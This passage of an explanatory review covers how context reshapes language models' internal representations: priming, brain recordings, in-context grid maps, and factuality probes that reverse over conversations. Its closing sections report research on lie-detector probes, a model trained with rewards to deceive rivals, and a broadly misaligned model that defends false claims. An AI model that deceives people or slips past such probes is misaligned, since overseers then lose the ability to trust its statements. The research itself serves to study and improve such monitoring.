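This seems to conflict with the sharp peak that Bajaj and colleagues found. The discrepancy may be because Ji-An and colleagues measured scores inside selected heads, before softmax magnifies the differences between them, while Bajaj and colleagues measured the output of whole models. In the human memory model, setting β to 1 makes recall follow the order of the list exactly, while setting it to 0.7 gives a more human-like pattern. A language model could contain heads with a human-like pattern and still produce output that looks more like strict copying.

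This comparison also has limits. Ji-An and colleagues point out that the heads they ablated might matter for reasons unrelated to the heads' human-like pattern. The memory model describes deliberate recall, whereas word-meaning priming doesn't seem to require people to consciously remember the earlier sentence.

Whether human priming depends on a memory of the sentence is unsettled. In other memory experiments, people remember highly expected and highly unexpected things better than things in between. Keller, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *No Effects of Predictability on Word-Meaning Priming and Incidental Memory*, reasoned that priming should show the same pattern if it uses the same kind of memory. They used sentences about getting a good workout by "riding" a bicycle, which makes the last word predictable, or by "lifting" one, which makes it surprising. They found priming in three experiments,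 but predictability made no significant difference.

This counts only weakly against one prediction of Gaskell's account. In a fourth experiment, the researchers tested memory for the last words directly, and predictability also had no significant effect. If these sentences don't produce the expected pattern in ordinary memory, we can learn little from its absence in priming about whether priming depends on ordinary memory.

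Even if people consult a stored sentence, they don't store it the way a model does. A model keeps every token in its context window and can copy the exact words, while people rarely repeat words from the earlier sentence. In Gaskell's account, sleep also moves some of a recent memory into stable knowledge, but an ordinary chatbot has no such process. *Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes adding one, modelled on sleep, to stop outdated information from interfering with newer information. The closest likeness is that both people and models may retrieve something about an earlier use when the word returns, although they store it, lose it and learn from it differently.

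### Recordings from the brain

Brain recordings can test whether the brain, like a transformer, represents a word differently in different contexts. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients listened to sentences whose words the researchers had sorted into nine groups by meaning, such as food, animals and actions. In the main set of recordings, 19 of 133 neurons responded selectively to certain groups. The researchers scored selectivity from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to all groups, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

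Some patients also heard the same words in scrambled order. Average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in nine neurons, and from 0.39 to 0.29 in recordings made with a second type of electrode. The neurons in the main recordings fired at similar overall rates in both conditions, so the drop probably does not just reflect a loss of attention. But scrambling removes grammar, the meaning of the whole sentence and the cues to each word, so the result does not show which of these the neurons depend on. The responses also distinguished words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son".

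Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, compared brain activity with a language model's vectors. Nine patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers tried to predict the signal at each electrode from vectors for the words. Contextual vectors from GPT-2 gave significant predictions at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where static vectors did not.

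Two further tests looked at what the context contributed. When the researchers replaced each word's contextual vectors with their average, the predictions became about as poor as with static vectors. Swapping vectors between different uses of the same word, such as two mentions of "monkey", also made the predictions substantially worse. The brain's response to a word therefore varies between uses, and the contextual vectors capture part of that variation. Some of it could reflect the previous words or a prediction of the next one, not a change in the word's meaning. The researchers also stress that the brain probably produces its contextual representations by different means from a transformer, which can process many words in parallel.

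*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues, 2024) reports a later analysis of the same podcast, using recordings from three patients with electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, an area important for language. The researchers learned a mapping from GPT-2's vectors to brain activity with 990 words, then used it to predict the response to 110 others. Contextual vectors again did better than static ones. This shows that GPT-2 and the brain arrange words in partly similar ways, but the study used only one occurrence of each word, so it could not examine how a single word's representation changes between occurrences.

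*Attention is all you need (in the brain)* reports a pattern that is closer to attention itself. In the hippocampus, the response to a word matched a weighted sum of the word's static vector and the vectors of the words that give it context. The worked example with "bank" also used a weighted sum. A similar result could also arise if the response to one word had not yet faded when the next arrived.

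#### Neurons that ignore the story

Other recordings from nearby parts of the brain found little effect of context. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and the amygdala, both in the medial temporal lobe. Nine patients learned short illustrated stories, two about each of two people or places. In one, the actor Jackie Chan was at the Iguazu waterfalls. Of 33 neurons that responded to a particular person or place, 32 responded the same way in both stories. The researchers could use the activity of all the neurons together to identify the person or place 84% of the time, but they identified the story at a rate close to chance.

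This is consistent with the podcast results. Jackie Chan is the same person in both stories, while "post" refers to different things in its two meanings. A neuron that represents a person should respond to that person wherever they appear.

The brain may connect an item to its context differently from a transformer. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports that largely separate neurons in the medial temporal lobe represent content and context, and that only 50 neurons represented specific combinations of a picture and a question. A transformer instead adds information about context to the vector that already represents the word. If the brain stored the accountancy sentence with separate neurons for "post" and for its setting, it could still retrieve one from the other, as Gaskell's account requires.

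#### Why these recordings do not test priming

All of these studies measured responses to words, people or places in their immediate context. In priming, an earlier context affects a word when it returns with no helpful words around it. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* comes somewhat closer to this, because it found that neurons selective for a noun became active again when people read a pronoun that referred to it. But readers have to connect "she" with an earlier noun to understand the sentence, whereas they don't have to connect a bare "post" with a job in an accountancy firm.

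In a direct test, researchers could first record patients' brain responses to many clear uses of "post" in each sense. The patients would then hear the accountancy sentence, the version with "job", or neither, followed 20 minutes later by "post" alone. Researchers could measure whether the response to "post" alone was closer to the typical pattern for jobs or for mail, just as they could measure where a model's vector for "post" lies between its two senses. A shift after the sentence with "post" but not after the one with "job" would show that an earlier use of the word changes its later representation in people. It would not show how, because either a strengthened link or a retrieved memory could produce that shift.

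## When the text gives a word a new meaning

In priming, a sentence makes one of the known meanings of "post" more likely. A text can also give a word a meaning it never had in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) start from the example of a model that reads about a new product called strawberry. Ideally, the model's vector for the word should then stop reflecting the fruit.

Cai and colleagues' explanation is harder to apply when the text gives a word a new meaning, because training has not supplied a sense for the later word to move towards. But such cases are easier to test, because experimenters who invent the new role know exactly what the vectors should reflect, and any trace of that role must come from the text. The vectors change, often strikingly, but researchers disagree about whether the change amounts to a new meaning and whether the model uses it.

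### Words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 common, unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a four-by-four grid. Two words were neighbours if one was directly above, below or beside the other. A program took a random walk over the grid, moving to a random neighbour at each step and writing down the word there. One walk begins "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model, Llama-3.1-8B, received only this list, with no mention of a grid, and had to predict the next word.

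The model's accuracy was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. The neighbours of "bird" were "apple", "car" and "milk", so a model that gave them 30%, 20% and 10% would score 0.6. Each word had three neighbours on average, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 0.19.

The researchers averaged each word's vectors in one layer over its uses in the last 50 tokens. They plotted the averages with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, called principal components, along which a set of vectors differs most. The first two components give each word a position on a flat plot. Once the model had read enough of the walk, the plot looked like the grid, a little squashed at the edges. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By layer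 26 they were almost opposite each other, which matched their places on the ring. Other models from the Llama and Gemma families gave similar results.

An arrangement like this, which reflects relations stated only in the current text, is called an in-context representation. Park and colleagues note that brain scans of the hippocampus and a neighbouring region suggest people also form a map of a network of pictures when shown random walks through it.

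Whether the grid gives "apple" a new meaning depends on what counts as meaning. Park and colleagues draw on conceptual role semantics, a theory in which a word's meaning depends on its role among other concepts. But being next to "bird" on a grid is a very limited role. A person who memorised the grid would still think that "apple" means a fruit and that somebody had used the word to label a square. Unlike "strawberry" in the scooter example, "apple" gets nothing new to refer to.

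### Dirichlet energy

A plot can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the vectors matched the grid. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every ordered pair, so each pair of neighbours counts twice.

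Suppose "apple", "bird" and "car" stand in a line in that order, and each word's vector is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, they follow the order of the line, both pairs of neighbours differ by 1, and the energy is 2 × (1² + 1²) = 4. If the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, they don't follow that order, the neighbours differ by 2 and 1, and the energy is higher, at 2 × (2² + 1²) = 10.

The energy would also be zero if all three words had the same vector, and halving every number in the vectors would quarter the energy without improving the match. Researchers therefore often divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, not just neighbours. That sum is 12 in both arrangements here, so the normalised energies are 0.33 and 0.83. Park and colleagues standardised the vectors as a check and found a similar but noisier pattern.

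The energy fell as the model read more of the walk, reaching its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues took this order to suggest that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They proposed that the model in effect searches for the lowest-energy arrangement, and they proved that such an arrangement, if it does not collapse to a single point, would show the shape of the grid in its first two principal components. The measured components had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with the predicted ones for the grid, but only about 0.75 for a hexagonal network.

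The order of events does not show that the map causes the predictions. A model could form the map and learn to predict neighbours for separate reasons, at slightly different speeds.

#### Could the model just be copying?

Park and colleagues considered a simpler possibility, that the model repeats words it has already seen next to the current one. They compared its accuracy with that of an ideal copier, which succeeds as soon as a word has appeared once. If there are n words and each position in the text is an independent random draw, the chance that a given word has appeared after l positions is

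1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 25 words, the first baseline reaches 87% after 50 positions. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. A second baseline, in which a word had to appear twice, did not match the model's curve either.

These comparisons rule out a perfect copier but not a slow or unreliable one. On the hexagonal networks, the model generally did worse than the ideal copier, as we would expect if it were copying imperfectly.

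#### Moving a word on the map

The researchers also changed the current word's vector directly, setting its position along the first two principal components to that of another word, as if moving "apple" to the square that belonged to "phone". The model's most probable next word was then a neighbour of the new square 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random change. Adjusting three components raised the figure to 68%.

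Park and colleagues conclude that these components have some causal role in the predictions but do not fully explain them. That role has two possible explanations, because the components that place the words on the grid also help to tell the words apart. Moving "apple" to the place of "phone" may therefore lead later attention heads to treat the current word as "phone" and copy whatever followed "phone" earlier. The prediction would change in the same way if the model were instead using the grid as a map.

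### When the words already have an order

Unlike the words on the grid, the days of the week are strongly related to one another, and earlier research had found that models' representations of them form a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order, so that the text linked days that are not adjacent in the week.

The calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the energy in those components fell as the text went on. The model's predictions, however, changed from the old order to the new one. The model at first gave more probability to the calendar neighbours, but that probability soon dropped as the text did not follow the calendar, and with more examples the model came to predict the new neighbours.

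So the model kept its old arrangement of the days and added a weaker one, which matched the model's predictions better. The first principal components show where vectors differ most, but those differences may not be the ones that most affect the output. Timkey and van Schijndel found much the same with the few large numbers that dominate cosine similarity. If the accountancy sentence moves a later "post" towards its job meaning, that shift could also be small compared with the rest of the vector and still determine the answer.

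### A simpler explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post in the ICLR conference's blog track, argues that the model does not need a map. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so an induction circuit that repeats one of those words always predicts a valid next word. After a long walk, the text contains nearly all the neighbours, and the circuit can spread its probability among them.

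To test this, Arditi ranked the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random text, then switched off the top heads of each kind while the model read walks of 1,400 words.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
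| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The model depends on both kinds of head. The row for 32 induction heads is the most relevant to the dispute, because accuracy fell by more than half while the grid remained visible. A good map is therefore not enough for good predictions. The model might still need the map, since induction heads could be the parts that use it.

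#### How mixing produces a grid

Arditi also proposes an explanation for the grid. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid. The average vector for "apple" over many uses therefore contains "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours.

A toy model shows that this could be sufficient. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, which PCA plots as a shapeless cloud, and then applied one step of mixing:

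new vector = old vector + average of the neighbours' old vectors

After this single step, the plot showed a clear grid.

A line of four words, "apple", "bird", "car" and "egg", shows why. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so we can treat their similarities as zero and their lengths as equal. After mixing, "apple" contains itself and "bird", while "bird" contains itself and half each of "apple" and "car". This overlap gives them a cosine similarity of 0.87. "Apple" and "car" share only some of "bird", so their similarity is 0.29. "Apple" and "egg" share nothing, so theirs stays at 0. Similarity falls with distance along the line, even though nothing in the calculation represents a line.

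Individual vectors in the real model fit this account. When "math" came after "plane", its vector tended to lie between the average vectors for "plane" and "math". After "egg", it tended to lie between those for "egg" and "math". The researchers produced the grid in the plots by averaging over many such uses. The model itself may never have a single vector for "math" that places it correctly among all its neighbours.

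#### What the toy model leaves out

Arditi lists several limits. The toy model adds a copy of the previous word's vector, but real attention heads pass that vector through learned tables that keep only part of it and may change that part considerably. The toy model also has a single step, whereas Llama has 32 layers with many heads each. Previous-token heads work from the first few words, so the toy model does not explain why the grid appears late. The experiments cover only one task, in which copying the next word happens to be enough.

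*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a fuller theory that may explain the delay. They assume that each word attends to its own earlier uses, its neighbours, all the words in the text, and the first token. This mixture accounts for over 70% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B. Early in a walk, a word's vector depends on the few neighbours that happen to have appeared. As the text grows, the vectors for different uses of the word converge, because each draws on a fair sample of the word's neighbours. Every layer repeats this mixing, which shrinks differences between adjacent words but preserves gradual changes across the grid.

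In this theory, energy falls because mixing removes sharp differences between neighbours, not because the model searches for low energy. It stays above zero because the gradual differences survive. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the energy in the smoothest components rose from layer to layer while the total fell. They also correctly predicted that the model would cope with occasional errors. When 1% of steps jumped to a random word, the model's predictions eventually stopped including such jumps.

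Under this theory, mixing may also erase a word's original meaning, because much of that meaning does not vary smoothly across the grid. The erasure can be far from complete, as the example of the days of the week shows. The theory also does not explain why training produces the attention patterns it assumes. Still, it shows how an orderly map can arise without any process dedicated to producing one.

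### Does the map do any work?

Even if the map is a by-product, the model could still use it, just as people have used the heat from light bulbs to hatch chicks. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the map and leave as much else as possible alone.

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the map's directions from the running vectors and left the attention heads on. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Ablating the 32 heads most involved in copying lowered it to 28%, and doing both lowered it to 20%, just above the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the copying heads are responsible for most of the accuracy, and that the geometry is part of how they produce it.

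The 20-point drop is good evidence that something in those directions matters, but it may not be the map itself. The directions also contain information about which word is current and which came before, and a copying circuit needs both. The experiment also used only one arrangement of the words. When Ransome put the same words in different places, the map appeared in almost unrelated directions, as we would expect if it consists of traces of each word's neighbours.

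#### A grid and a ring at once

In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B word sequences that alternately followed a grid and a ring. In one version, both shapes used the same 16 words, so "apple" had one set of neighbours in some stretches of 100 words and another set in others. When the text was split evenly between the two shapes, they found both in the averaged vectors, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that a circuit that only collects word pairs would have produced a single blend.

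This evidence is mostly visual, and the researchers' one numerical measure does not support it. For the ring on its own, normalised energy rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 words, but a better match should have lowered it. The researchers do not report applying the neighbour-mixing formula to the same mixture, which would have shown whether a blend can also produce both shapes.

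Their strongest evidence comes from activation patching. They prepared 200 pairs of texts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended with the same word. They copied the last word's vector from one text into the other and measured how far the predictions moved towards the neighbours in the source text, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The last figure is weak evidence because layer 30 is so close to the output.

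From layer 26 on, patching also favoured neighbours of the final word that had never appeared next to it in the text that received the vector. The model could not have copied these words from that text, but it could have copied them from the source text, because a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times on average. By layer 26, the patched vector may already have contained predictions that induction heads had retrieved from the source.

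In another experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a method called steering. They subtracted the average vector for ring texts from the average for grid texts and added a multiple of the difference while the model read new ring texts. Adding the difference moved the predictions 45% of the way from the ring to the grid, compared with about 2% for a random vector of the same length and about −1% for a vector computed from shuffled labels. Subtracting it moved them the other way.

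One direction therefore influenced predictions across hundreds of texts, which is hard to explain if the model stores only separate word pairs. But 45% is slightly less than halfway. If the model's preferences for the ring and the grid are about equally strong, it has no preference at the halfway point, so steering may have weakened its preference for the ring without creating one for the grid. Steering also had much less effect on links the model had not seen.

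Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying circuits and a representation of the overall structure work together. This is plausible and fits Ransome's results, but the evidence for copying is stronger, because copying could also explain several findings presented as signs of an overall structure.

### Different contexts, different changes

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how Gemma 2 27B represents the grid task, ordinary text, and questions and answers. They treated the vectors of successive words as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turned at each point. A straighter path may make the next word easier to predict, since the model could continue in the same direction.

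In ordinary text, paths became straighter in the middle layers, much more so than in shuffled text. On a six-by-six grid, they became straighter as the walk grew longer. This straightening correlated (0.87) with better predictions, measured by the gap between the scores for neighbours and for other words.

The result was different for question-and-answer prompts, in which the researchers showed the model examples such as a country followed by its capital. The path through the fixed formatting between question and answer straightened with every example, but the path through the answer did not change. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of context. They did not intervene on the model, so they cannot show that straightening helps prediction, even on the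 grid.

Their comparison is relevant to priming because a word-association test is a series of short questions and answers, and a pattern of change found in long random walks might not occur in that format.

One of their experiments also tests the copying explanation. They built a grid of 16 hidden places and gave each place four words of similar meaning, such as four animals. At each step of the walk, the model saw one of that place's four words at random. The researchers left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring places. The model still scored the missing neighbours above words from non-adjacent places, though by a smaller margin than for pairs it had seen.

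An induction circuit that matches exact words could not do this, because the pair had never occurred, but one that matches similar words might. Feucht and colleagues found heads that copy meanings rather than exact words, and the words at each place in this experiment were chosen to be similar. If "dog" has appeared before "river", such heads might predict "river" after "cat". The experiment would be more decisive if the words at each place had only their neighbours in common.

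### Using the map for something else

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the map they learn in context for anything beyond continuing the walk. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the response, and inert if researchers can find it there but the model does not use it.

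The experiments used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, with words arranged in grids and lines. Each model was given a walk, which is a sequence of words where each one neighbours the last. When the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, the models reliably chose a valid neighbour. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin their reply with the next word, although their vectors represented the layout about equally well in both conditions.

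The two conditions differed by only a few formatting tokens, but these may matter a great deal to an induction circuit because they change the current token. The current token is the last word of the walk when the model continues a walk, but a formatting marker when it begins a reply. What followed earlier markers doesn't help predict the next word. In the word-association test, formatting tokens also separate "post" from the chatbot's answer.

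Another test required the models to work out a rule from examples. The prompt gave the walk, then examples that linked each word to the one two squares below it, and then a new word for the model to match in the same way. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. They did about as well when the rule was a single step, where picking any neighbour seen in the walk would have scored 33%. When the researchers instead stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The vectors of the words in the examples also matched the grid less well than the vectors of the same words in the walk, so the map had not fully carried over to the examples.

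Models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids. These models are from 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do much better.

#### Examples that make the map useful

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), a reply to this study, suggests that whether a model uses the map depends on the prompt. The researchers put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the two-step task. Each had its own walk, examples and answer, with the words in different places, so the model could not copy the answer from an earlier demonstration. Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested, and it improved even when the demonstrations used a network of a different shape.

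The demonstrations moved the map into different directions in the vectors but did not improve it. A probe trained on the new directions failed on the old ones. With or without the demonstrations, a linear probe identified which words were neighbours about equally well, and normalised energy hardly changed. Attention at the point of the answer also shifted from the examples of the rule towards the walk.

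To test whether the model used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. They say the model still used the map only partially and that part of the gain came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely candidates. Even so, information that has almost no effect after one prompt can be useful after another.

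### Applying this to "post"

Cai and colleagues' fourth premise is that an earlier use of "post" makes the vector of a later one more job-like. On the grid, "apple" moves close to "bird", probably just because the model has added traces of nearby words to its vector. This doesn't suggest that the model represents an apple as something like a bird. A later "post" could likewise move towards the average job vector without changing sense, by picking up traces of words such as "accepted" and "firm" that are common in sentences about jobs.

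An experiment could separate these possibilities with a sentence whose individual words suggest one meaning of "post" while the sentence as a whole requires the other. In "To sort its letters and parcels, the firm advertised a vacant post", "post" means a job, but "letters" and "parcels" are associated with mail. If the representation of a later "post" carries only traces of the words around the earlier one, this sentence should shift it less towards jobs than the accountancy sentence does, and perhaps towards mail. If it carries the earlier word's sense, both sentences should shift it towards jobs.

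The fifth premise is that the changed vector changes the answer. In Arditi's ablations and in Lepori and colleagues' reply condition, arrangements in the vectors remained while the predictions got much worse, so finding a job-like vector for "post" would not show that it produces the answer "work". The copying explanation also does not fully apply to priming. Repeating an earlier word is always correct on the grid, but ChatGPT still showed priming after Cai and colleagues excluded answers that repeated words from the sentence.

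Removing the job-like part of the later "post", as suggested earlier, would test this premise directly. But the demonstrations changed the use of the map so much that one negative result would not be enough to conclude that the shift has no effect. Researchers would first need to repeat the test with several sets of instructions, including some with worked examples of the association task.

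## Changes over a conversation and what they mean for reading a model's internals

To test whether an earlier use of "post" shifts a later one toward the job sense, researchers would measure how far the later vector has moved along the direction from the mail sense to the job sense. This works only if the direction means the same thing at both points in the text. If it doesn't, the measurement could change even though the word's meaning hasn't.

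Context could change a model's vectors in two similar ways. It may move a word's vector within a fixed space, as it moved "bank" towards rivers in the worked example. Or it may change what a direction in that space represents, so that the same score means something different later in the text. Most of the evidence so far concerns movement within a fixed space.

Two common tools for reading a model's internals assume that directions keep their meaning. A linear probe reads a property, such as factuality, from one direction in the model's vectors:

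score = w · h + b

Here h is the vector, w is a direction learned from labelled examples and b is a fixed number. Researchers usually fit w and b once and then apply them to new text. Some hope to detect lies by checking with them whether a model represents its own statement as false.

A sparse autoencoder splits each vector into a few features from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active the corresponding feature is. Most f values are zero. Researchers name a feature after reading passages in which it is very active, then use that name wherever the feature appears. If a direction's meaning changed during a conversation, the name would become wrong, and researchers could not tell from the numbers.

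### A direction for factual answers

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) looked for such changes in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. The researchers prepared generic yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and other yes/no questions about the topic of a particular conversation. They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the vector at the answer. This let them see how the model represented even the answer it would not have given.

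They fitted a probe that separated factual from non-factual answers to the generic questions. To track it over a conversation, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. These invented scores show how it works for one question of each kind:

| | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
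|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Generic question, after it | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Question on the topic, before it | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Question on the topic, after it | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin for a set of questions is the sum, over all the questions, of the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers higher overall. A change that shifts both scores equally, such as every score falling by 4, does not affect the margin.

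### Opposite day

In the first test, a short scripted conversation, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the two examples that follow, the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and describes the Earth as a million times larger than the sun.

Before this conversation, the probe cleanly separated true from false answers to new generic questions. The announcement weakened the separation, and the examples reversed it. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Another model, Qwen3 14B, gave similar but noisier results.

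Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe may never have measured factuality. Developers train chatbots to answer factually, so in ordinary prompts the factual answer is also the appropriate one. On opposite day, a false answer is appropriate. Gemma's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe followed the answers that fit the rules of the game.

The researchers therefore fitted a stronger direction. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training examples and labelled every answer by its truth. To fit these examples, the new direction had to reflect something that stayed the same when the user asked for false answers. They then used this direction in the longer conversations.

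### Longer conversations

One conversation came from earlier research and concerned whether a chatbot is conscious. The other was a scripted role-play about chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed them as though it had. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same while the margin for questions on the topic turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as the share of factual answers shows:

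| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The study counts a model's denial that it has conscious experiences as factual, though philosophers dispute this. The chakras conversation is a clearer test because its answers are less open to argument.

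The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Explicit fiction, where the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one, had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model named Gemma that became conscious changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the other conversations did.

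The changes were also partly reversible. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions moved substantially back towards the factual answers, though not above zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 95% of them correctly.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it uses context less well. The researchers tested only a few conversations, so we can't say how often ordinary conversations have this effect.

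#### Steering at different points

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction has the same effect on the output throughout a conversation. They fitted a direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether "yes" was correct. In a short prompt, adding this direction to the model's vectors made "yes" more likely. The same addition still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely on the chakras questions.

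The reversal is the study's most direct evidence that a direction can change in meaning, at least in its effect on the answer. But it appeared in only one of the two conversations. It also involved a different direction at a different position, so it does not show whether the factuality direction influences the model's answers.

### What the factuality probe measured

The margins may have reversed because the model's assessment of the facts changed, because the model was representing what its current role would say, or because the probe never measured factuality. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, because the margin changed with the model's role in the debate and hardly changed after fiction. A settled change in the model's assessment would probably not reverse with every message.

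The second and third readings are compatible. Suppose the direction represents what the current speaker would sincerely claim. On opposite day, the speaker knows its answers are false, so a probe for sincere views would still rank the true answers higher. In the chakras conversation, the speaker sincerely makes false claims about chakras but holds ordinary views about sound and space. Such a probe would give the results that Lampinen and colleagues found, including the stable margin for generic questions, without measuring factuality. The direction would keep its meaning throughout, and only the vectors would move.

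#### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail to distinguish two properties. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit, either 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. The true answer and the answer the game requires are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. If researchers fit a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned.

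A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is a complete reversal. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with rewards for deceiving rivals, the probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so they still contained information about the truth despite the first probe's low score. However, the prompt in this game states the secret bit, so the second probe may only have found a copy of the input.

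*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) suggests that a probe that appears to track truth may instead track another property, whether the model sticks to an answer. Tran fitted probes to models' first answers in a quiz, then kept the probes fixed as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose for wrong answers that the model kept when the user asked again. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649. There was some support for the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in four other models.

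#### Does the model still represent the truth?

If a conversation really changed a model's assessment of the facts, a better probe should also fail. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B, characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same character description so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the character. On Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes had AUROCs from 0.33 to 0.90.

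The researchers then trained a new probe with extra examples in which the instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on the other two models. Gemma 3 27B therefore still represented true and false answers differently while playing characters who denied the facts. However, each test was a single question and answer, and von Klinski and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

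A model's behaviour can add to the evidence from a probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical figures such as Darwin. When the models were only prompted to play a figure, a truth probe gave false claims the figure would have believed scores close to those of other false claims. After training on examples of the figure's speech, Llama 3.3 70B defended the figure's false beliefs only 14% of the time when a user questioned them.

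The tests could detect deeper changes. In a version of Llama that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, false claims moved further towards the true side of the probe. The model defended such claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time.

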